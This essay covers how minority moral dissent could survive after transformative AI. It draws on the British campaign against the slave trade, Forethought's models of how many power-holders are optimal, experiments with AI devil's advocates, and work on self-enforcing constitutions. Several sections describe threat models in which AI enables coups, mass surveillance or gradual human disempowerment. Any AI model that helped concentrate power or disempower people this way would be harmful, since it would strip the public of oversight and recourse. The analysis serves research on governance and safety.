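# Designing institutions after advanced AI that keep room for minority moral dissent

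## What does a moral minority need in order to change a society?

Minority moral dissent occurs when a small group openly rejects a moral view held by most people or by those in power. Opposition to slavery and the demand for women's votes both began this way. Most dissenting groups change nothing, and some hold views that nobody should want to prevail. But a society that has made a moral mistake often first learns of it from a few people whom the rest find tiresome or dangerous. It can learn this only if those people are able to live, meet and be heard.

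Some philosophers and AI researchers now ask whether a moral minority could still change a society after transformative AI, meaning AI able to do most of the work that people do, including governing, policing and fighting, so that society reorganizes around it. They are concerned with power-holders, the people or bodies that can impose major collective decisions or whose consent such decisions require. Today even a harsh government needs workers, clerks, soldiers and taxpayers. A government that had machines to replace them all could ignore its critics for as long as it liked. The extreme outcome is lock-in, a state in which people who come to object to a set of values or institutions can no longer change it.

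Several proposals aim to prevent this by deliberately protecting dissent. We can judge them better if we know what a successful minority relied on, and the British campaign against the slave trade left unusually full records.

### The campaign against the slave trade

The slave trade was central to British imperial commerce in the eighteenth century. The first organized opposition came from the Society of Friends, or Quakers, a Protestant sect of about 50,000 people whose religion shut them out of public life. *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery* (Jones, 1998) describes how long the sect took to change its own mind. Its London Yearly Meeting spoke against slavery from the 1720s, but it didn't require members to avoid slave trading until 1761 or agree to expel offenders until 1774.

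The Quakers then began campaigning outside their own sect. In 1783, according to Anti-Slavery International's *Anti-Slavery Movement*, 300 of them sent Parliament its first petition against the slave trade. Six Quakers formed an informal committee and placed articles in newspapers from Cork to Newcastle, while an official committee sent out 11,000 copies of a tract through the sect's correspondents. In May 1787 a wider group founded the Society for the Abolition of the Slave Trade. Nine of the twelve members of its London committee were Quakers. The other three included Granville Sharp, who had fought a famous court case over a slave's freedom, and Thomas Clarkson, who became the campaign's travelling organizer.

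By then the abolitionists had largely won the argument among educated people with no money in the trade, but they lacked a way to turn that opinion into law. Within two months the committee had a list of 130 correspondents around the country, and in its first year it printed 76,758 copies of pamphlets and reports. In December 1787 a group in Manchester raised a petition from the town's inhabitants at large and spent almost £130 on newspaper notices urging other towns to follow. The petition carried 10,639 signatures, according to Understanding Slavery's *Campaigning against Slavery*. More than a hundred petitions reached Parliament in 1788, and 519 in 1792. The historian Seymour Drescher estimated that the 1792 petitions carried about 390,000 signatures, which Jones thinks is slightly high.

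Parliament moved slowly. The prime minister, William Pitt, set up an inquiry in 1788, and the following year William Wilberforce secured a select committee, as UK Parliament's *Wilberforce makes the case* recounts. In April 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, then set 1796 as the end date. The House of Lords stalled by taking its own evidence.

France executed its king in January 1793 and was at war with Britain by February. Opponents portrayed abolition as a revolutionary cause, supporters drifted away, and the government turned against popular movements of every kind. The London committee met in May 1804 for the first time in seven years. It now avoided public meetings, and in 1806 it asked supporters to write to their members of Parliament separately so that the letters would look spontaneous. The Act abolishing the British slave trade received royal assent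 on 25 March 1807, but slavery continued in Britain's colonies until the 1830s.

### What the campaigners relied on

Most of the activists earned their living from trade, so no minister or bishop could dismiss them. In the Exeter subscription lists of 1788, a quarter of the donors were shopkeepers, another quarter small manufacturers and a sixth merchants. William Tuke, a wholesale grocer in York, took subscriptions over the counter of his shop. Clarkson was more exposed because he hoped for a career in the Church, and the Bishop of Bangor warned him that the cause would block his promotion. William Roscoe of Liverpool, whose banking partner was one of the port's leading slave traders, published against the slave trade but tried for twenty years to hide his views from his neighbours.

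Roscoe's case also shows how privacy can help a moral minority. The Liverpool abolitionists worked under cover of a literary society. Elsewhere, abolitionists campaigned through networks they already used for family news and business. In one letter, Tuke described abolitionist feeling in York on one side and wrote his coffee and tea accounts on the other. These ties mattered most when the public campaign collapsed. Sociologists use the term "abeyance structures" for connections that let a movement go quiet under repression and start again later. Jones applies the term to the abolitionists, who could write to a thousand friends in the country within weeks of reconvening in 1804.

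Printing helped abolitionists reach people they did not know. The committee's printer, James Phillips, supplied about half the names on its first list of correspondents from his business contacts. In Manchester, abolitionists owned both of the newspapers that the local campaign used. The National Library of Scotland notes that the pamphlets sold at prices ordinary readers could afford. Print also let some of the trade's victims speak for themselves. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, both former slaves, published books against slavery, and Equiano's became a bestseller (Global Nonviolent Action Database, *British citizens campaign for the abolition of the slave trade, 1787-1807*).

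The campaign also had help from abroad. Pennsylvania's Quakers had turned against slaveholding earlier and pressed their British brethren to act. William Dillwyn, one of the London committee's most active members, was himself a Pennsylvanian who had sided with the Crown. The campaign offers less evidence about the value of being able to leave, and some of it is grim. Leaving is of little use without somewhere fit to go, as the free settlement in Sierra Leone illustrates. In 1787 philanthropists shipped a party of London's black poor there to found it. Disease had cut the settlers to 130 by September 1788, and local Africans burned the town two months later.

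The last support was a Parliament that could not wholly ignore the public. Few people could vote, but many of those who couldn't were able to petition Parliament, according to UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament*. The public could also apply economic pressure. Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people gave up West Indian sugar in 1791 and 1792, and he hoped that the government, which taxed sugar, would yield to protect its revenue.

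Accounts differ on how far this pressure explains abolition. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* credits supporters inside Parliament rather than mass support. Drescher argues that the public played a large part even in the final years. Jones takes a middle position, arguing that voters did extract pledges in the 1806 election, but that the bill that destroyed much of the trade that year passed partly because it attracted so little notice. The sugar boycott failed as an economic weapon. This evidence suggests that popular pressure put abolition on Parliament's agenda and that insiders passed it when the timing suited them. Both the public campaign and the insiders needed a legislature that had real power and that no single person controlled.

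One success cannot prove that each of these supports was necessary, but the years after 1793 allow a rough comparison within the same case. The campaigners had the same arguments, the same trades and many of the same friends, but they had lost the freedom to organize in public, and they made almost no progress for a decade.

### Five conditions, and what AI could do to them

The campaign suggests a short list of things that a moral minority needs. Transformative AI could weaken every one of them.

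- *An independent living.* If human labour is no longer needed, a dissenter's income may depend on whoever owns or taxes the machines, and that payer can stop paying.
- *Private association.* AI can read and sort everyone's messages cheaply, where a government once had to choose whom to watch.
- *A way to reach the public.* If most information passes through a few AI systems, whoever sets their behaviour can bury an argument without banning it.
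- *Allies or refuge out of the ruler's reach.* A single country with a decisive lead in AI could extend its reach until there was no outside left.
- *Rulers who need the ruled.* Automated police and soldiers do not hesitate over an order, and a treasury that lives on machine labour has little to fear from a boycott or a strike.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the philosopher William MacAskill warns that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. He also told 80,000 Hours that people already take political and ethical questions to AI systems, and that a handful of companies, or a few people within them, decide how those systems behave. AI could also help dissenters. MacAskill suggests giving citizens highly capable AI advisers and building communication tools that AI censors would struggle to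 block. Whether AI helps or hinders dissenters depends largely on who controls the systems when they arrive.

Rapid technological change would also make it harder for a minority to persuade others in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in under ten years, while human thought and institutions would continue at their usual pace. The abolitionists took twenty years to get from forming a committee to winning an Act, and the Quakers had already spent fifty years persuading their own members. At ten times the pace, the technology of those twenty years would arrive in two, and a minority might have barely begun to make its case when others made the important decisions.

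### Viatopia

It is hard to say what a good society after AI should look like if nobody knows which of today's minorities is right. MacAskill proposes aiming for a good intermediate position instead of a destination. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) introduces its title word for a stage at which society is on course for a future close to the best possible, whatever that future turns out to be. MacAskill compares a society aiming for viatopia to lost travellers who do not know where they should end up, but climb to higher ground because they know they need to see more of the country.

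In the essay, MacAskill borrows the idea of "primary goods" from the political philosopher John Rawls, who meant things any rational person would want whatever else they wanted. MacAskill suggests that a society has equivalents, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It also needs ways to guide its own direction, including keeping a wide range of futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time. One version of this is the "long reflection", an earlier idea of MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, in which humanity uses a safe and stable period to work out what a good life is before committing itself.

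MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. The first, utopianism, is to pick an ideal society and build towards it. Its record is poor because each generation has been sure of its ideal and later generations have found that ideal repellent. The second is to tackle the most urgent problems one at a time, without a general picture of where society should go. Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it protopianism. MacAskill sees much in its favour but doubts that it can work when many enormous problems arrive together and someone has to rank them, for instance by choosing between faster AI for the sake of medicine and slower AI for the sake of wisdom.

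Abolition looks fairly piecemeal. The London committee attacked the slave trade and publicly denied any plan to free the slaves. But the committee had a direction, and it would not accept better conditions on slave ships as a substitute for ending the trade. James Ramsay, one of its pamphleteers, wrote, "Regulate murder as you please, it still remains murder." That combination of limited steps and a firm sense of what was wrong is close to what MacAskill wants. It is less clear that viatopia settles how to rank goals that conflict. Its list, which MacAskill calls provisional, includes both abundance and safety, and choosing between faster and slower AI means trading one against the other.

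The same humility supports keeping many moral views alive. If the present majority is probably wrong about something important, a small and unpopular group may hold the correct view, or nobody may hold it yet. Better arguments cannot change people's minds over time if those who would make them have given up or fallen silent. This does not settle how much diversity is justified, since some minority views are worse than what they would replace. MacAskill wants viatopian institutions to be stable enough that no one can easily overturn them, but AI that can make tolerant institutions permanent can do the same for intolerant ones.

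### Five kinds of protection

Proposals for protecting dissent fall into five groups. Guarantees of exit would let people or groups leave a community or state whose values they reject. Protections for private communication would keep people in power from reading what dissenters write to one another or mapping whom they know. Programmes for defensive and decentralized technology would speed up the development of tools that help people protect themselves without giving a central authority more control. Rules on petition and protest would shield people who make public demands and require those in power to respond. Pluralism requirements would make AI developers build systems that serve or reflect many sets of values.

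Any of these proposals could look sound and still fail in practice, depending on who would enforce it and what a power-holder would lose by breaking it. The antislavery campaign had both sturdy and fragile protections. Petitioning was well established long before 1787, but it had force only while Parliament had reason to care, and it helped the campaigners little once the government had turned against popular movements. The Quakers' network of meetings, banks and businesses was a small centre of power, and it outlasted the repression. The test for each proposal is whether it would spread power, as the Quaker network did on a small scale, or depends on power already being spread out, which may no longer be the case after transformative AI.

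## How much moral diversity is worth protecting?

The case for keeping many moral views alive doesn't settle how many are enough. A society that gave every view a share of power might struggle to agree on anything, and a few of those views would be dangerous. *The value of moral diversity*, which the research group Forethought posted on the EA Forum in April 2026, estimates that a near-best future would be most likely with roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000 power-holders. This estimate assumes that they would differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do.

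That range is for the number of people with power over the future, which could fall to a handful even if everyone alive kept the right to an opinion about it. Forethought describes several ways this might happen. A group inside an AI company or a government could use AI to stage a coup. Automation could shift wealth from workers to the owners of capital. One country could come to dominate the world, leaving the large decisions to its citizens or its rulers.

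### A few committed people and an easygoing majority

The first model sorts power-holders into three kinds. "Bodhisattvas" are strongly committed to the correct moral values, meaning those the author would endorse on reflection. In the essay's example, they want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" have equally large ambitions that need the same resources. They might want to keep space untouched, or to fill it with copies of themselves. "Easygoers", the great majority, would be happy with a pleasant human civilization in the Milky Way and care little about the rest of the universe.

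Suppose the resources of space then go to auction. The easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, while the bodhisattvas and rivals buy the distant ones cheaply. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, all equally rich, the share of possible value achieved is B/(B+R). With no rivals, a single bodhisattva among thousands of easygoers would achieve nearly all the possible value.

The model depends on this trade. Suppose instead that power-holders divided the universe equally and each used only their own part. If 1 in 10,000 people were bodhisattvas, they would on average control 1/10,000 of the universe, whether there were ten power-holders or ten million. A larger group would make the outcome more predictable but no better on average. With trade, the first bodhisattva adds far more value than the second, so it helps to have enough power-holders that at least one is a bodhisattva.

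Let p be the rate of bodhisattvas in the population, q the rate of rivals and N the number of power-holders. When at least one bodhisattva or rival is present, the bodhisattvas' average share is p/(p+q). When neither is present, nobody pursues the distant resources and the share is zero. This gives:

Expected share = p/(p+q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

In Forethought's example, both rates are 1 in 10,000. The first factor is then one half, so the expected share is half the chance that at least one person of either kind holds power.

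| Power-holders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva or rival | Expected share of value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 50% |

Above 100,000, further power-holders bring in rivals as fast as bodhisattvas, and the average stays at 50%.

Forethought guesses that between 0.1% and 50% of people would devote most of their resources to doing good as they see it, that 10% to 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of those would start from the right intuitions. Nobody knows the true rates, and multiplying the extremes gives anything from 1 in 4 people to 1 in a million who meet all three conditions. Because this range covers so many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in the number of people holding power adds roughly the same expected value, up to somewhere between 100,000 and a million people.

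The result also depends on how common rivals are. If they were ten times as common as bodhisattvas, the expected share could never rise above 9%. If one person in ten were a rival and one in 10,000 a bodhisattva, the share would stay near 0.1% however many people held power. Forethought acknowledges that easygoers might also come to want more resources, for instance because new technology let them benefit personally from consuming huge amounts. Bodhisattvas could then no longer buy most of the universe cheaply.

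### Shared goods, better reflection and destroyers

A second model covers the case in which most people do want more than their share. Each person cares most about a private project but also cares a little about a good that everyone values, which Forethought calls a moral public good. Suppose that each person values a unit of spending on the shared good m times as much as a unit on their own project. A person acting alone would give up 1 to gain only m, so they won't contribute. If N people agree to contribute a unit each, each gives up 1 and gains m × N, so the agreement is worthwhile once N reaches 1/m. If m is one-thousandth, that takes a thousand people. Forethought spreads its guesses for m evenly across the orders of magnitude between one-millionth and 1, so this benefit also grows up to about a million power-holders. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor (2026), in *Moral public goods are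 a big deal*, treat such agreements as a major influence on how good the future will be.

A larger group can also split into factions. In Forethought's example, ten people from ten countries would agree to fund a shared good, but twenty people, two from each country, would pair off to fund national glory. But on the essay's figures, each of the twenty would get more value from the shared project (2.2 units) than from the national one (1.6). The pairs would break away only if nothing held them to the larger agreement, and the same is true of the original ten.

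Diversity could also improve how power-holders think about their values. A lone dictator might hear only from flatterers, human or artificial, who depend on the dictator for everything, while equals are freer to argue. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of power-holders from one to between ten and a hundred, and only if they mix with one another. A rare moral view might also contain an insight that others would accept if someone developed it properly, and a larger group is more likely to include someone willing to do so. Forethought thinks this benefit stops growing at about 10,000 power-holders.

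A larger group is also more likely to include a "destroyer", someone able and willing to ruin the future for everyone. Forethought's examples include setting off a physical process that destroys the universe, or threatening to do so to extort concessions. It guesses that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people would be destroyers. If 1 in a million people is a destroyer, the expected share in the worked example stays at 43% with 10,000 power-holders, falls from 50% to 45% with 100,000, and falls to 18% with a million. Across the whole range of guesses, Forethought finds that adding power-holders helps up to about 10,000 and then does harm. It gives this model less weight because it doubts that one person could do so much damage without the others foreseeing and preventing it.

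### How far to trust the estimate

Forethought calls some of these inputs wild guesses and warns that the final range is very sensitive to them. The model also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power, the likelihood that people who seize power are worse than average, and the possibility that correct values have diminishing returns, so that a universe devoted entirely to one good would be little better than a universe half devoted to it. All three would favour spreading power more widely, and Forethought's best guess is that the ideal number is above the range its models suggest.

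Power-holders are also unlikely to resemble a random sample of humanity. People who stage a coup together will probably share an employer or a political circle. If 10,000 officials had only 100 distinct moral outlooks among them, equally shared, they would count as only 100 people in the worked example, and the expected share would fall from 43% to 1%. The number of power-holders is therefore a poor measure of whether a society has kept enough diversity. Even so, the models support the firm conclusion that falling from millions of power-holders to a few dozen would lose far more than falling from billions to millions. Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups matters more than preventing slower, more diffuse concentration, such as rising wealth inequality.

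None of this gives a reason to silence anyone. Destroyers are dangerous because of what they can do, and a person with an opinion but no resources lacks that power. Philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen go further in a draft paper that *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes, arguing that society gains when some people explore unusual moral visions because a few may turn out to be real advances, even though most will be mistaken.

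### Why permission to speak is not enough

People without power can also champion rare values, but Forethought sees three obstacles. They might lack the means to develop their ideas, especially access to highly capable AI. They might depend on the goodwill of the powerful and hold back for fear of losing it. The powerful also might not take them seriously. A law protecting speech would remove none of these obstacles. Roscoe, the Liverpool abolitionist, had the legal right to speak but still hid his views from his neighbours.

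In practice, protecting dissent would mean protecting what dissenters own and control, such as an income nobody can cut off, computing power, or votes in decision-making bodies. The petitions against the slave trade are a partial counterexample, since many signers had no vote, but the petitions worked only while Parliament had reason to listen.

### Could AI supply the dissent?

Forethought also describes how real minorities might become unnecessary. Some power-holders might be "superreflectors", who would instruct their AI systems to build the best case for every known human value system and then invent millions of new ones. Forethought expects a superreflector to bring all the benefits that sincere champions of rare values would, and more. It guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this, so it expects little further benefit of this kind from having more than 10,000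 power-holders.

Psychologists have studied a similar substitution for decades. Organizations that want the benefits of disagreement without the friction often appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as a sincere dissenter, and she describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

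In the first experiment, begun in 1998, four people sat at a table behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on one of eight compensation bands, from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Every participant initially favoured less than $150,000. The experimenters had scripted all the arguments that each participant saw from the other three. Two of the others always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. Both kinds of dissenter used the same arguments.

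When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and weighed both sides. Participants who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the view they already held, and the pretended dissent seemed to help them convince themselves that they had been right.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tried to make devil's advocacy more effective by making the role-player more believable. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same scripted dissent in every group. The accomplice was presented either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate whose own views were unknown, openly opposed to the assigned position, or openly in favor of it. Participants then proposed as many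 solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. The advocate who openly believed the assigned position had no significant effect, even though this advocate differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to argue it.

Nemeth's explanation is that there is little point in engaging with a person who is playing a part, because nobody can change their mind. A sincere dissenter who persists at some personal sacrifice makes others consider that they may be wrong. These experiments measured thoughts and proposed solutions, not whether a group reached the right answer. *The dissemination of critical unshared information* reports that minority dissent led groups to consider more of the facts that only some members knew, but only partly improved their decisions. Groups in which every member preferred a different option did better than groups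 with a single dissenter.

AI may avoid some of the weaknesses of a person playing devil's advocate. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people argue unconvincingly for things they do not believe, and describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate improved group predictions of risk under some conditions. Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Beyond One User and One Model*, point out that when software routinely raises objections, no team member has to face the social consequences of doing so.

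*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test so far. The researchers put 96 people in South Korea into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" whose bonus supposedly depended on the seniors. Instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments at intervals. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel.

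Juniors' rating of the discussion rose from 3.79 without AI to 4.92 with the independent AI critic, on a seven-point scale. An earlier and smaller study by the same team, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), also found that lone dissenters felt less isolated when an AI disagreed too. But when the AI passed on the junior's own views, the rating fell to 2.92, and the juniors' sense that they could safely speak fell from 4.25 to 3.17. The seniors dismissed their colleague's opinion because they thought a machine had produced it. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior explained.

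In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026), group decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Lee and Lee conclude that neither AI design was enough to change outcomes. They add that the organizations that most need such a system may be the least likely to adopt it, or may adopt it in a form that serves the majority. The experiment is a limited test of simulated dissent because only 12 juniors used each AI design, their dissent was partly role-played, and the system ran on GPT-4o, a model far weaker than today's.

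People do not always discount AI. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants facing moral choices followed an AI that explained its reasoning about as closely as they followed a group of people. With the human group, 56% of participants' spoken answers differed sharply from their private written answers, compared with under 3% with the AI. This suggests that participants were not just outwardly complying with the AI. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that people were less willing to adopt wording from partners they thought were AI, but this reluctance weakened when AI agents made up more of the group.

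Hiding the AI's identity does not solve the problem either. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) tested undisclosed AI personas in small teams, with 572 groups in all. In a creative task, one contrarian AI lowered discussion quality by about 0.9 standard deviations compared with all-human groups. In an ethics task, one contrarian AI made little difference, but two lowered discussion quality by about 0.7 standard deviations. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) found that contrarian AI teammates reduced people's satisfaction with teamwork and sense of safety. Discomfort alone is weak evidence of failure, since Nemeth observes that sincere dissent also causes conflict and dislike.

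The results on persuasion only partly undermine Forethought's suggestion. Unlike a senior colleague who hopes to finish a meeting, a superreflector would have asked for the challenge and would want to learn from it. Today's AI systems can already help such a person find arguments that no living minority has made. But the suggestion works only if a superreflector exists, holds power and stays curious. A ruler who tires of simulated critics can switch them off or tell them to be gentler, and loses nothing. Real dissenters with their own resources can keep arguing after the ruler stops asking, and can withhold something the ruler wants.

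## What makes the powerful keep a promise to tolerate dissent?

A constitution can promise free speech, but the government that makes the promise usually also controls the police. Political scientists call a limit on government "self-enforcing" when officials respect it because breaking it would leave them worse off. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) argued that a stable democracy depends on such limits.

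Weingast modelled the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. One person who resists an unlawful arrest achieves little, but a government will probably back down if half the country resists. People will risk resisting only if they expect others to do the same, and they may disagree about whether the government has done anything wrong. Their interests also differ, since silencing an unpopular sect leaves most people no worse off and may even please them. On this view, a written constitution is useful because it sets limits in advance, so that people can see when a ruler has broken them and can expect others to see it too.

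According to *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, for a constitution to enforce itself, it must set clear public limits on rulers, benefit both rulers and citizens, and serve the politically important groups. Moral minorities such as small sects are rarely among those groups, so a constitution could meet all three conditions without protecting them.

Rulers also depend on their own staff. *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* notes that constitutional rules often have no effect, and suggests that the real constraint is the administrators who carry out a ruler's policies. Tax collectors can stop a ruler without any public protest by refusing to collect an illegal tax. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, likewise criticize social scientists who equate law with a government strong enough to enforce its own rules.

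### Votes as a commitment

A promise is hard to trust when the reason for making it may soon disappear. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, used this problem to explain why rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave votes to poor people who would then tax them. The elites feared revolution and could respond by handing out money or sharing power. Handing out money was cheaper, but the poor knew the payments would stop once the danger had passed. The vote let the poor set taxes themselves in later years.

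In the model, revolution is a serious threat only in some years. Suppose, with invented figures, that a poor household would have an income of 50 a year without transfers, 70 with them, and 60 after a revolution, which destroys part of the economy. If the threat arises in one year out of ten and the elite makes transfers only in those years, the household can expect an average of 52. That is less than it would get by revolting, so the elite has to offer the vote, which brings 70 every year. If the threat arises in eight years out of ten, the average rises to 66, which is more than revolution would bring, and the elite can keep power to itself.

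Oddly, this means a well-organized public may be less likely to win the vote, because it can keep the elite paying even without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy. The welfare state gave German workers money without giving them permission to dissent. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) notes that Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party he was competing with for workers' support.

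British history fits the theory fairly well. When Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831, after two decades of riots, he told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". In the 1850s, Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote further, but the House of Commons saw no need. It extended the vote in 1867, after a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. *Crisis without Collapse* cites a study by Aidt and Jensen finding that extensions of the vote across Europe between 1820 and 1938 tracked indicators of revolutionary threat.

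Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed alongside fear, especially to votes for women. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) gives a rival explanation for another concession, in which elites grant others secure property because this encourages investment. That motive also depends on ordinary people having something productive to invest.

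The model assumes that nobody can take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this by arguing that people become harder to exclude once they have formed political parties. But their own survey includes France, which introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848 and then restricted it in 1850, taking the vote from 2.8 million men. Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the following year. The right to vote can therefore secure other promises only while something prevents those in power from taking it away.

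### The enforcement test

The enforcement test asks who would uphold a protection, by what means, and what a power-holder would lose by breaking it. A simple inequality captures the last part. A promise to tolerate dissent holds while:

D + C + pL > G

- *D* is the direct cost of repression, such as the money and staff needed to find dissenters and silence them.
- *C* is the cooperation that the ruler would lose, for instance through unpaid taxes, disobeyed orders, strikes or boycotts.
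- *p* is the chance that others retaliate. They might be courts, rival politicians, foreign governments or other citizens.
- *L* is what the ruler would lose if they did.
- *G* is what the ruler would gain by silencing the dissenters.

In an invented example, D is 1, C is 6 and G is 8. The ruler sees a 0.4 probability of retaliation, which would cause a loss of 10, so pL is 4. By breaking the promise, the ruler would lose 11 (D + C + pL) and gain 8 (G), so the ruler leaves the dissenters alone.

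If machines replace the workers and soldiers, nobody's refusal to work or fight matters any more, so C falls to 0. The ruler now loses 5 by breaking the promise and still gains 8, so the ruler breaks it, even though the law has not changed and the ruler may like the dissenters no less than before. For retaliation alone to restore the promise, its chance would have to rise above 0.7. Automation might well lower that chance, since cheap surveillance would make repression easier and help a ruler stop allies from organizing.

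The inequality describes what the ruler expects, so an overconfident ruler may attack dissenters and regret it. A ruler can also avoid a clear breach, for example by tightening the rules for registering a charity until no critical charity qualifies. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) models the choice between breaking rules openly and eroding them by formally legal means. If erosion succeeds with probability w and open abuse succeeds with probability o, a ruler who tries both succeeds with probability w + (1 − w)o. With w at 30% and o at 20%, the total is 44%. The paper adds that successful erosion can weaken the institutions that would have resisted open abuse. Erosion also keeps p low because other people may never agree that a violation occurred.

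The five families of proposals work on different terms.

| Proposal | Main terms it is meant to raise | How |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed exit | C | People who leave take their work, skills and taxes with them |
| Private communication | D and p | Dissenters are harder to find, and their allies can organize |
| Defensive and decentralized technology | D | People can protect themselves, so repression takes more effort |
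| Protected petition and protest | C and p | Abuses become public, and supporters can act together |
| Pluralism requirements on AI | D and p | Censorship takes more work, and minority arguments still reach possible allies |

None of the five mainly raises L, the amount a ruler would lose to retaliation. That loss depends on whether anyone else has enough power to retaliate effectively, so some researchers put more weight on measures to keep power spread out.

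### Do written rights change how governments behave?

If protections depend on who can defend them, some constitutional rights should work better than others. Chilton and Versteeg (2016), in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, tested this with six political rights. They expected "organizational" rights, such as the rights to unionize and to form political parties, to have more effect than rights people exercise as individuals, because organizational rights create bodies with the motive and the means to defend them.

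Such a test has to account for governments choosing their own constitutions. A government that already tolerates unions may be more willing to write union rights into its constitution, which would make the text look more effective than it is. In the working-paper version, Chilton and Versteeg used a statistical method designed to reduce this bias.

They extended the work in a 2020 book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, which Linos reviews in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*. For each right, the book compares countries that have it with countries that do not, then compares countries before and after they adopted it. It also uses event studies, which line countries up by the year of adoption and control for other influences. An appendix reports four main comparisons and nine further regressions as checks. The book also includes case studies of Russia, Turkey, Myanmar, Poland and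 Colombia, among other countries.

As the theory predicts, constitutional guarantees of religious freedom and of the rights to form unions and political parties make those rights harder to violate. Guarantees of individual rights, such as free speech and freedom from torture, make little difference, nor do guarantees of social rights such as education. Colombia was a hard case for the theory because its courts actively enforce the right to health, but Chilton and Versteeg found important limits even there.

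Chilton and Versteeg argue that churches, unions and parties give members regular benefits, which hold the group together when defending it becomes dangerous. A legally recognized organization can also open a bank account, go to court, replace its leaders and keep its members' names from the government. Newspapers often defend free speech and hospitals often defend health care, but Chilton and Versteeg do not think either has the same combination of members, means and motive. In Poland, protest groups that formed after the government had begun to suppress dissent could not stop the suppression.

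Even the stronger rights tend to slow a government down rather than stop it, though a delay sometimes ends a policy for good. They can do this in autocracies too. In a Summary, Judgment post on their book, Chilton and Versteeg explain that rulers who want to appear to follow the constitution find it hard to ignore an organization that publicly catches them breaking it.

This is among the best evidence on written rights, but cross-country data on repression are patchy, and it is debatable which rights count as organizational. The Russian Orthodox Church, one of the book's examples, did not have to assert its constitutional rights for many years because it was too powerful for Vladimir Putin to challenge. The church's power may explain its freedom better than the constitution does. In an early check during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments everywhere restricted rights, Linos found that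 religious and union rights seemed somewhat less threatened than the rights to free movement or education. The right to form political parties seemed only slightly less threatened than those two.

The findings imply that a constitution protects a lone critic less than it protects a congregation. The Quakers had meetings, money and a membership long before they had a campaign. But automation may weaken some organizational rights more than others. A union's main threat is to stop work, which matters less if machines do the work. A church does not depend on its members' labour in the same way, although it still needs a government that prefers not to offend them.

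### What automation could take away

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve human interests partly because they cannot function without people. People influence them visibly through voting and consumer choice. They also have influence because they are needed as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, but this is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need them.

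Kulveit and colleagues trace this through three parts of the state. Governments that depend on taxes have a reason to educate people and help them prosper. Governments also recruit their police and soldiers from the population, so they cannot harm it too badly without risking a mutiny, and individual officers can refuse orders. Human judges and officials use discretion when they apply the law. AI could supply the revenue, enforce the orders and apply the rules. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections might continue but have less influence, and that a government would lose less by rolling back civil liberties. This would make C smaller in the inequality.

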